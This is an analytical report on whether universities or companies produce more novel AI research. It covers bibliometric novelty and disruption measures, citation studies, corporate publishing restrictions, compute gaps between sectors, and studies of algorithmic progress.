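| Proteins: AlphaFold2 | DeepMind, 2020 | About 128 Google chips, several weeks | DeepMind, then universities | Median error of 0.96 ångströms against 2.8 |
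| Alternatives: Mamba | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, 2023 | About 5,000 billion billion operations | AI21 Labs, Tencent, IBM, Nvidia | Matched Transformers twice its size |

Universities published the first break with earlier methods in four of the six rows, but the two breaks that changed their fields most abruptly came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Companies usually produced the best results afterwards, with exceptions in images and proteins.

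The count depends on how far back one looks. One can credit Montreal with the Transformer by treating it as an extension of attention, and Chicago with AlphaFold2 by treating it as an extension of Xu's work. Looking further back can also shift credit to industry. Xu's network came from Microsoft, and the mathematics of state-space models goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960 while working at a research institute owned by an aircraft manufacturer.

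These are also hand-picked successes, and a different selection would give a different score. Including GANs would add to the universities' score, and including word2vec, a 2013 Google method for representing words as lists of numbers, would add to the companies'. The selection includes no failures. In 2017, the year of the Transformer, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed "capsule" networks to replace the convolutional networks that had made Hinton's group famous, but few researchers adopted them. Nobody has compiled a list of such attempts from either sector.

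## What publication and patent data show about novelty and influence

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publication records statistically, are less selective than histories of famous methods. They cover every paper at a set of conferences, including the thousands that had no influence, so researchers can compare rates as well as totals. But nobody can read 200,000 papers and judge which ones rethought a method, so researchers estimate novelty with formulas based on reference lists, later citations or technical terms. How well the results test the common view depends on what those formulas measure.

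### Two formulas for novelty

Atypicality measures how unusual the combinations of sources in a paper's reference list are. Brian Uzzi and co-authors introduced the method in 2013. They took every pair of journals or conferences that a paper cites together and counted how often the same pair appears together across the literature. They then shuffled the citations at random on a computer, many times over, to see how often the pair would appear by chance. Each pair gets a z-score:

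z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Two machine-learning conferences might appear together 900 times when chance would give 400, with a standard deviation of 50. Their z-score is 10, which makes them a very ordinary pair. A machine-learning conference and a radiology journal might appear together 10 times when chance would give 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Their z-score is −3, so the pair is rarer than chance would predict.

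A paper that cites five different venues contains ten pairs of venues. The median of the pairs' z-scores shows how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th-percentile score, called the paper's atypicality, shows how unusual its oddest combinations are. A lower atypicality score means a more novel paper, which is confusing, so some researchers reverse the sign.

The disruption index uses citations that a work receives after publication. It measures whether later papers cite the work instead of the earlier work it built on. Researchers sort later papers into those that cite only the work, those that cite it together with at least one of its sources, and those that cite only the sources:

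index = (papers citing only the work − papers citing both) / all the later papers

If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite it with its sources and 20 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The index ranges from 1, when all the later papers cite only the work, to −1, when all of them cite both the work and its sources. If 400 papers had cited only the sources, the index would fall to about 0.08, because most researchers would still be using the older work directly.

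### Conference papers up to 2020

Liang and colleagues applied both formulas to papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020, covering computer vision, language processing, machine learning, data mining and robotics. They compared all-academic, all-industry and mixed teams, classifying each team by its members' employers at the time of publication.

Industry teams had more influence. Among AI papers from 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than academic ones to be highly cited, meaning that their citations over five years put them in the top tenth of AI papers from that year. Industry papers also had a disruption index 42% higher on average.

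Academic teams did better on atypicality, with a median score in 2020 that was 2.8 times that of industry teams. This figure is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size, because ratios between atypicality scores have no natural meaning. The scores are z-scores, which can be negative, and a score of zero means that a pair of sources is as common as chance would predict.

Some of these differences could exist because companies write papers in larger teams, hire better-known researchers or work in different subfields. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted models that adjust for team size, the authors' years of experience and citation records, publication year and subfield. The estimates below show how far each kind of team was from the overall average. The citation estimates use the logarithm of a paper's citations over three years, and the signs for atypicality are reversed so that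 a higher number means more unusual combinations.

| Type of team | Citations, unadjusted | Citations, full model | Atypicality, unadjusted | Atypicality, full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic | −0.225 | −0.170 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Industry | 0.038 | 0.014 | −15.6 | −11.5 |
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.156 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Both differences remain after the adjustments. If the logarithms are natural, industry papers still received roughly 20% more citations than academic papers. Adjusting for citation records matters here because companies had hired many prominent academics, whose papers would probably have attracted attention anywhere. The gap in atypicality shrank from 26 points to 21.

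Atypicality varied more by subfield than by employer. Robotics papers scored 46 points higher than language-processing papers, more than twice the gap between academia and industry. Each additional author added about 3 points. A comparison that ignored subfield and team size could easily mistake their effects for the effect of working at a university.

Liang and colleagues write that mixed teams were the most novel before any adjustment and that academic teams overtook them after adjusting for team size. In their table, however, academic teams rank first even before the adjustment, at 10.5 against 5.1. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between purely academic and purely industry teams, since academic teams are well ahead in both the text and the table.

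That does make it harder to assess their conclusion that mixed teams behave like industry teams and do not share academia's novelty. The citation results in the table fit this conclusion, since mixed teams are much closer to industry than to academia. On atypicality, though, mixed teams are 7.5 points below academic teams and 13.4 points above industry teams in the full model, so they look somewhat more academic.

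Among papers by mixed teams, those whose first and last authors both worked in industry were the most cited and the most disruptive. Unusual combinations of sources were more common when the last author was an academic, even if the first author worked at a company. Papers with an academic first author and a company last author were more conventional. The last author of an AI paper is usually the senior one, so this pattern suggests that the person who directs a project affects its novelty more than the person who carries it out. But doctoral students on company internships would typically produce the more conventional kind of paper, and students who want to do unconventional work may avoid such internships.

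### Who gets cited

Other data confirm that company papers attract more attention. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Preprints with at least one company author had 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. A few heavily cited papers raise these averages considerably, since the median paper had one citation or none. After adjusting for the year, the size of the collaboration and the topic, Klinger and colleagues still found that company involvement roughly doubled a paper's expected citations.

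In a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Simon Rodriguez, Tim Hwang and Rebecca Gelles compared leading American companies and universities. Nearly all the major company laboratories published far fewer machine-learning papers than the universities did, but the laboratories' papers drew more citations. Even so, papers written only by university authors had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most cited since 2010. Companies contributed to the most cited papers more often in collaboration with universities than alone.

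None of this shows that company research is better. Academics need publications for their careers, so they have reason to publish weak results, whereas a company can choose not to write them up. If a company's internal reviewers reject the least interesting papers, the remaining papers will be cited more on average even if the underlying research is no better. Companies may also make their work easier to use. Klinger and colleagues found that companies were over-represented in a topic about source code and the code-sharing site GitHub, and researchers who use someone's code usually cite the paper behind it.

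Liang and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared models instead of papers. They used a list of 173 notable language and vision models, chosen for reasons such as high citation counts, record performance when published, or wide use. Around 2012, academic teams still produced most of the models with record performance. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 such models and academic teams produced 2.

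This count supports the first half of the common view, that companies lead in improving an approach once the field has accepted it. It is less useful for the second half, because a list of successful language and vision models mostly records which team got the best results from neural networks. It also leaves out models from mixed teams and doesn't show whether computing power, hiring or management gave companies their lead.

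### Why company papers look more disruptive

Liang and colleagues found that company papers were more disruptive than academic ones, meaning that they did more to make earlier work obsolete. This counts against the common view that universities replace methods and companies refine them.

The result is weaker than the 42% figure suggests. An average disruption index can be close to zero, so a tiny absolute difference can be a large percentage. Liang and colleagues also report a test statistic of 2.75, which implies a probability of about 0.6% that chance alone would produce so large a gap, not the less than 0.1% they state. The difference is probably real, but the evidence is modest for a sample of more than 20,000 papers.

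More importantly, a refinement can score very well. Suppose a company releases an improved version of a standard image network and many researchers start using it. Over the next few years, 150 papers cite only the new version, 30 cite it along with one of its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The index is (150 − 30) / 200 = 0.6. Now suppose a university group proposes a completely different kind of network, and other researchers discuss it alongside the older work it challenges. If 20 papers cite only the new proposal, 40 cite it with its sources, and 40 cite only the sources, the index is (20 − 40) / 100 = −0.2. The improved version scores higher because most papers cite it instead of its predecessor, even though researchers didn't have to change their approach to use it.

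Liang and colleagues offer the similar explanation that industry teams often propose new network architectures that make earlier ones outdated. Some of these, such as the Transformer, forced specialists to abandon what they knew, while others were better versions of a familiar design. Because most people in the field build on the latest strong model, they will cite both kinds of paper in place of the earlier work those papers built on.

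The length of a reference list also affects the score. A later paper counts as citing both the original and its sources if it cites the original and even one of those sources, so a paper with 60 references has more chances to have its score lowered than a paper with 15. Subjects also differ in whether authors cite the history of a tool or only the version they used. The 42% figure is a simple comparison of averages that doesn't adjust for subfield or team size. The models that do adjust for them cover only citations and atypicality.

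The disruption data count against the claim that companies only refine work that universities have already made important, because other researchers often stopped citing what came before the companies' work. The data don't refute the weaker claim that academics do more rethinking.

### Unusual references and new methods

Atypicality has the opposite problem, because a paper can cite an unusual combination of sources without rethinking anything. One of the highly atypical papers that Liang and colleagues examined applied Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, to chest X-rays. It presumably cites both machine-learning conferences and medical journals. The work may be valuable to radiologists, but it doesn't require machine-learning researchers to give up an accepted method.

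Zhao and colleagues make the general objection that scores derived from citations may wrongly count interdisciplinary work as novel. This matters when comparing the sectors because academics do more of the interdisciplinary work. In the preprint data, Klinger and colleagues found that academic researchers were relatively specialised in medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, law and ethics. Companies were more specialised in recommendation systems, advertising, graphics processors and several techniques closely related to deep learning.

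Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, but their categories are too broad to remove this difference. They classed MICCAI and MIDL, two medical imaging conferences, as computer vision. A university paper on brain scans and a company paper on labelling photographs could therefore both count as vision papers. The brain-scan paper would almost certainly have the more unusual references. Repeating the analysis without the medical conferences would show how much of academia's lead comes from medical imaging.

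The measure can also miss major changes of method. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, drew mainly on earlier work in machine learning and language processing, so its combinations of sources were probably quite ordinary. Its novelty was in removing recurrence, and a reference list doesn't show which components a paper left out. Diffusion models would be easier to detect because they draw on ideas from thermodynamics.

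Borrowing a method from another field can still be a rethinking for the field that adopts it, as when Jinbo Xu used image-recognition networks on proteins. A paper's reference list alone can't distinguish this from a routine application. Telling them apart requires checking whether researchers in the adopting field later changed how they worked.

The atypicality gap is good evidence that academic teams combine more distant bodies of literature. This may give them more chances to find replacement methods, in line with March's idea of exploration, but the gap is only indirect evidence that they find more such methods.

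### Language-processing papers and patents

Zhao and colleagues examined the contents of papers and patents rather than their reference lists. They collected 17,783 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022, and 25,305 US patents on language technology from the same period. A program extracted the names of methods, tools, datasets and evaluation measures from the full texts.

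Zhao and colleagues then used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific writing, to turn each name into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar terms have similar lists. The distance between two terms is 1 minus their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely their lists point in the same direction. They called the most distant tenth of pairs novel and scored each document by the share of its pairs that are novel. A typical paper mentions about 35 terms, which form 595 pairs, so a score of 0.10 means about 60 novel pairs.

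The researchers counted the most novel tenth of each year's papers and patents as highly novel, then used odds ratios to compare academic with industry documents. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that academic and industry documents had the same odds of being highly novel.

| | Academic documents | Industry documents | Average novelty, academic | Average novelty, industry | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
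| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 11,965 | 1,409 | 0.1013 | 0.0987 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| Patents | 470 | 21,669 | 0.1373 | 0.1146 | 2.14 | 1.45 |

When Zhao and colleagues pooled papers and patents, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.32. This figure combines two different comparisons, because most of the academic documents are papers and nearly all the industry documents are patents.

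For papers alone, the academic advantage is small. An odds ratio of 1.23 means that if 10% of industry papers were highly novel, about 12% of academic papers would be. The estimate is only marginally significant, meaning that chance would produce such a gap more often than researchers usually accept. The difference in average novelty was no longer significant once Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the number of authors, institutions and terms. A separate analysis found a small academic lead among the most novel papers and no clear difference among the least novel. If universities have an advantage, it comes from a few unusual papers, and the typical academic paper is about as novel as the typical industry paper.

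The gap between academic and industry patents is larger and statistically firmer, but selection could explain some of it. Companies have commercial reasons to patent routine improvements, while a university with few patents may apply only for its most distinctive inventions. With 470 academic patents against more than 21,000 from industry, even a modest difference in what each side considers worth patenting could produce the result. Patent lawyers also write claims in broad language to extend protection, which makes the terms less precise.

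When terms were separated by kind, papers from industry and academia barely differed in how distant the methods they combined were from each other, or in how distant a method was from the measure used to evaluate it. If universities specialised in rethinking methods, one would expect them to combine more distant methods than industry, but they did not. Industry made more distant combinations whenever a dataset was involved, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to companies' access to larger collections of data. Academics made more distant combinations of tools and evaluation measures.

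The scores can mislead because SciBERT receives only a method's name, not a description. Two nearly identical techniques with dissimilar names could look far apart, and an original technique with a familiar-sounding name could look ordinary. New terms also appear quickly in this field. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert ratings to check the scores against, so nobody knows how often specialists would agree that a high-scoring paper is novel.

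On collaboration, they agree more with Liang and colleagues' conclusion than with the table in that paper. Joint papers were not significantly more likely than industry papers to be highly novel (adjusted odds ratio about 1.06), but their average score, 0.1015, was almost the same as that of academic papers. The differences between the averages are too small to show which sector joint papers resemble.

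### The range of topics each sector studies

A sector can also help to replace methods by continuing to study alternatives, as a few groups did with neural networks. Scores for individual papers would not capture the value of this work, but Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of each sector's research as a whole.

The study used a program to group words that tend to occur together in abstracts, producing more than 500 usable topics. One measure of concentration adds up the squares of the topics' shares. If a sector spreads its work evenly over ten topics, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If half of its work is on one topic and the rest is spread evenly over the other nine, the sum is about 0.28. Other measures also account for how different the topics are, so work on vision and medieval law would count as more varied than work on two kinds of image network.

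Because academia publishes more and would naturally cover a wider range of research, the study compared random samples of 1,000 academic papers and 1,000 papers involving companies, all published after 2015. The company papers were less varied on all nine versions of the study's measures. The difference may be larger between purely academic and purely company research, since about 60% of the company papers also had an author from an educational institution.

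The evidence about individual organisations is less consistent. Klinger and colleagues analysed 188 universities, companies and other bodies with at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each published. Of their 18 estimates of how being a company affects research variety, only five are statistically significant, and three of those point towards more variety. Half of the 18 also come from models that include a separate effect for each organisation. These models can't reliably distinguish that effect from the effect of being a company, because an organisation's status as a company doesn't change over the three years studied.

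The elite American universities MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Smaller universities in other countries tended to be broader. If academia preserves alternatives to deep learning, the universities best known for AI research may not be doing most of that work.

*Mapping Research Agendas in U.S. Corporate AI Laboratories*, another CSET brief, examined papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies often concentrated on very different subfields. A company with a narrow programme can therefore still explore something its rivals ignore.

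Klinger and colleagues concede that some of academia's breadth may come from inertia, or from lacking the skills and equipment to adopt the best techniques. For example, academics were relatively specialised in swarm optimisation, in which many simple candidate solutions move through a space of possibilities and share information. Such work could be the next neglected idea to succeed, or an old approach that most of the field had good reason to leave. Publication data can't show whether researchers are persisting with a promising alternative or are reluctant to change.

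### What companies leave out of the record

All these comparisons depend on what companies choose to publish, and companies have become less willing to publish. In early 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that large firms had spent a decade attracting academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, leading companies began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

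Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

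*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks researchers' moves, suggested that the restrictions may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. But three-fifths of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most of those who left probably didn't do so mainly to publish freely.

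Many younger companies publish hardly any research. A study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, released in July 2026, covered all 317 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars that existed between 1998 and 2025. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, more than half of the companies had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Together, the 317 companies accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

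These figures leave out Google, Microsoft and other publicly traded companies, which have published far more. They also leave out blog posts and technical reports, in which many AI companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in the same news report that the form of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results and build on them. By that standard, a start-up with no papers might be more open than a company that publishes many but withholds the code, data or weights others need.

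Even so, companies are withholding more of those parts. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on a study that found the industry withholding key information. Outside researchers may also face limits. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what independent testers could release, out of concern for trade secrets.

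Secrecy could bias the comparison in either direction. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to withhold mostly applied work, which would make the companies' full research even narrower than what they publish. But companies may have the most reason to hide the most broadly useful methods. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta points out in the Chinese report that Google patented parts of the Transformer but nobody pays it for using them. This is an example of Arrow's problem, in which the owner of a discovery can't collect its value, and an obvious response is to keep the next discovery secret.

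A small amount of hidden work could change some of the results. If 10% of the 1,409 industry papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample were highly novel, adding about 32 highly novel papers would raise the share to 12% and close the gap with academia. That is fewer than two papers a year across the whole industry. The much larger gap in atypicality that Liang and colleagues found would be harder to explain this way.

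Their data end in 2020 and Zhao and colleagues' in 2022, before most of the retreat from publishing, so the new restrictions can't explain the differences either study found. Studies of later years will be harder to interpret, because a fall in the novelty of company papers after 2023 could mean that companies had stopped exploring, or only that they had stopped publishing what they found. Embargoes also make it harder to tell who had an idea first. If a university group publishes an idea in March that a company had tested in January and held back until July, the university will appear to have originated it.

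## Who builds the largest models, and how far compute explains it

Secrecy distorts counts of released models less than counts of papers, because a company can keep a paper secret but has to release a model to sell it. Model counts are also narrower, since they measure only who finished and launched an important system.

### The latest counts

Most of these counts start from Epoch's database of "notable" models, which its staff choose by hand on criteria such as a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or a high citation rate. Using a snapshot from 12 February 2026, Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), collaborations between industry and academia produced 5, other organisations 2, and academia alone 1. For 2024, Epoch found none from academia alone, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026),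 an article for the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body.

Most companies don't build these models either. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 between them.

The definition of academia used here includes non-profit institutes, which may account for one or both of the "other" models, but academia's total for 2025 would still be at most three. The criteria also favour record scores and citations, as they did for the notable models that Liang and colleagues counted, and this is a more important limitation. A university group that tries out a new kind of network at small scale breaks no record and has few citations at first, so the count is very weak evidence of who thinks of new methods.

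### How the balance shifted

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced industry's growing dominance of AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that industry and academia had fairly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. By the time of the article, the largest models in any given year, measured by number of weights, came from industry 96% of the time. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and companies supplied the leading benchmark models 91% of the time.

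Companies had also hired many researchers. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Since 2006, industry hiring had risen eightfold, while the number of research faculty had stayed roughly flat. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

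These trends don't show how much of industry's lead comes from compute, because companies acquired processors, data and people over the same years. The 29-fold difference in model size is good evidence of a compute gap, but the lead on benchmarks could be due as much to hiring as to compute.

Thompson offers a reason why money might matter more in AI than in other sciences. In drug research, a university can identify a target in the body at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. Thompson argues that AI research is harder to divide this way, because new functions have to be built on top of an entire existing model. If that is right, the division of labour in the economic model of Aghion and colleagues would be hard to apply to AI, because it depends on a university finishing an inexpensive early stage and handing it over to a company.

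### What academics have to work with

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University. A typical academic AI researcher in the survey could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting cloud computers. These figures are rough because the survey had only about 50 respondents.

Universities also differ greatly in research spending. Median research spending in American computing departments that award doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely increased. A professor in a well-funded department may have more in common with a company researcher than with a professor at a small state university.

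The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, models and data. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is now planning how a permanent version will run.

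If older shared machines are a guide, the country's most research-intensive universities are likely to benefit most. From 2014 to 2023, their researchers made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities are also the best able to manage without public machines, but a shared supercomputer can still be the only way for someone at a small college to run a large experiment.

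### A month on four processors and on a thousand

A short calculation shows what the gap means in practice. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Training rarely keeps a processor fully busy, so the calculation assumes 40% of that rate. A 30-day month has about 2.59 million seconds.

operations per processor per month = 1,000 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 1,000 billion billion

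In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute the experiments behind several well-known methods used. The table compares three of these estimates, and the compute for one run of the largest Mamba model, with what four H100s and a thousand H100s could do in a month.

| Work | Operations (billion billion) | Four H100s | 1,000 H100s |
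| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper | 40 | About 100 times over | About 26,000 times over |
| One training run of the largest Mamba model | 5,000 | Less than one run (36 days each) | About 200 runs |
| DeepMind's "Chinchilla" experiments on network size and data (2022) | 105,000 | 4% of the work (25 months in all) | About 10 times over |
| Meta's experiments on predicting several words at once (2024) | 385,000 | 1% of the work (nearly 8 years in all) | Between 2 and 3 times over |

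The comparison overstates the small group's computing power, since many university processors are older than the H100 and several people may have to share them. A thousand processors is also not many for a leading company. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

Compute may explain industry's lead in refinement because a group with more processors can test more changes. If each trial of a small change takes 100 billion billion operations and one trial in twenty produces an improvement, a group with four processors can run about 40 trials a month and find two improvements. A group with a thousand processors can run about 10,000 trials and find 500, although many of those improvements will overlap or cancel out.

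The same figures give less support to the claim that universities are better at rethinking. More compute helps with exploring as well as refining. The company could set aside 1% of its trials for strange ideas and still test about a hundred a month, more than the university group's entire output. If academics do explore more, it must be because companies choose to use their compute for other things, or because academics who can't compete at refinement turn to something else.

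### Do researchers say they lack compute?

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues gave evidence in 2024 that academics do turn to other work. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) summarises this evidence as showing that academic-only teams have declined at the leading conferences and that public research has moved towards evaluating and building on models that companies release. Many academics who were priced out of training large models studied or adapted the companies' models, whereas the common view predicts that they would look for a replacement for large models.

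In a 2025 count of foundation-model papers from industry and academia, Yuexing Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more graphics processors had higher acceptance rates and more citations. But these institutions also tend to have better-known researchers, so the processors may not be the reason. Hao and colleagues did not find a strong relationship between compute and whether authors worked in a university or a company, which is surprising if compute is the main difference between the sectors. This may be because most papers from either sector use far less computing than the famous models do.

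A survey from CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, gives the main reason to doubt that compute is what holds academics back. For "Resource Democratization: Is Compute the Binding Constraint on AI Research?" (2024), Rebecca Gelles and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers. The respondents worried more about finding talent and good data than about compute, and academics differed little from industry researchers. The exceptions were those already using a lot of compute, who wanted more.

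These answers don't rule out compute as a cause. A researcher with four processors learns to choose projects that need only four, and may then truthfully report that compute isn't limiting the current project. The survey is also old for this field, but it suggests that giving a typical academic group more processors would change little at first, because the group lacks both the people and the plans to use them.

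Trišović and Sivaloganathan studied how funding relates to researchers' use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite these models. They used a language model to sort the papers into those that only mention a foundation model, those that use one as it is, and those that extend one by training it further or building on it. Papers whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to extend a model. Papers whose authors had received credits for a company's cloud service were no more likely to do so, but they used closed models more often, which researchers can reach only through a company's interface.

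This suggests that the form of support matters as well as the amount. A grant of machine time lets researchers alter a model, whereas credits may only let them query it. But support was not assigned at random, and a group that already planned to extend a model would have had more reason to ask for machine time. Also, 44% of the papers had no funding section or acknowledgement.

A paper with at least one company author was also more likely to extend a model, even after Trišović and Sivaloganathan accounted for the funding it acknowledged. They think company collaborators may bring skills and contacts as well as computing. An earlier study by Stefano Bianchini, Moritz Müller and Pierre Pelletier found that social connections mattered more than access to compute in whether scientists took up AI. But that study is about scientists who use AI as a tool, and inventing a new kind of network takes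 much more computing than classifying cells.

Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which makes it an example of refinement from outside industry. The Allen Institute is far better equipped than a typical university group, however, and similar scores on a few benchmarks don't establish that the two models are equally capable.

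### Who developed the methods inside leading models

The companies that release the largest models did not invent all the methods they use. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed 36 methods used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the paper that introduced each method, Barnett estimated the total number of operations and the speed of the hardware used.

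Barnett asked whether legal limits on compute would slow progress. Limiting each project to either eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the methods.

Industry produced 29 of the methods on the list and academia produced 7, or about a fifth. Academia's share of the notable models of 2025 was much smaller, at 1 in 95.

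| Computing in the original paper | Academic methods | Industry methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 billion billion operations, hardware no faster than eight H100s | 5 | 6 |
| Under 1,000 billion billion operations, faster hardware | 1 | 5 |
| Under 1,000 billion billion operations, hardware not reported | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 billion billion operations or more | 1 | 17 |

Academia supplied 5 of the 11 methods in the first row and only 2 of the other 25. If computing needs were unrelated to sector, academia would do at least this well in the first row about 2% of the time. The cut-off points are somewhat arbitrary and 36 methods is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if limited access to compute keeps academics out of work that needs a lot of it.

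Compute can't be the whole explanation, because companies also produced slightly more than half of the methods that needed little compute, despite publishing far fewer papers than universities. One reason may be that company researchers work alongside people who train large models and know what needs fixing. Another is that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, as Barnett notes. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3.

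The five inexpensive academic methods are mostly refinements:

- Byte-pair encoding splits rare words into fragments, so a model can handle words it has seldom met.
- RMSNorm is a simpler way of rescaling the numbers that pass between layers.
- AdamW corrects a flaw in a popular rule for adjusting weights.
- FlashAttention computes exactly the same attention as before with less movement of data in and out of memory.
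- Warp specialization divides up the work inside a graphics processor more efficiently.

A specialist could adopt any of these without giving up the accepted approach. The Transformer, the one method on the list that clearly displaced an approach, came from Google and is in the same inexpensive row. In this sample, the sectors differ much more in how much their methods cost to develop than in whether they refined existing methods or rethought them.

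The academic methods also weaken Thompson's argument that AI research can't be divided up. University researchers developed AdamW, RMSNorm and byte-pair encoding on modest equipment, and Meta used them as components of Llama 3.

Barnett's figures have large gaps. They cover only the experiments described in papers, so they leave out failed attempts and most later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. They also omit the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose methods may have taken much more compute to develop.

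Developing new methods is quickly becoming harder for small groups. Excluding methods that needed negligible computing, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a method nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, which would keep a thousand H100 GPUs busy for about a month, or four of them for about twenty years.

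### Improvements that appear only at scale

An inexpensive experiment is of little use if its results don't hold for large models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that improvement had come from.

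The researchers, most of them at MIT, took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing the weakened network needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured gain over an older recurrent network was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7.

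They then trained networks of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, to see how the advantage changed. Most refinements made since 2017 gave about the same percentage saving at every size, but the saving from switching from recurrent networks to Transformers grew. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2023, and estimated that the early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the recurrent network.

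The other improvement that grew with scale was a better way to divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more data. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments corrected it in 2022. The correction contributed a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. All the improvements that didn't depend on scale together contributed a factor of 2.6. The estimated total is the product of these three factors, about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

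Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only about 20% of total progress. They treated its advantage as a fixed multiple, but acknowledged that this could understate the gain if the design made it easier to use more computing effectively. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the design did make this easier.

For a network trained with 10 million billion operations, a tiny amount, better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period. By comparison, chips that doubled in performance every two years would improve by a factor of 32 in a decade. Researchers with small machines have therefore probably gained much less from published ideas than companies training the largest models, which became thousands of times more efficient by using them.

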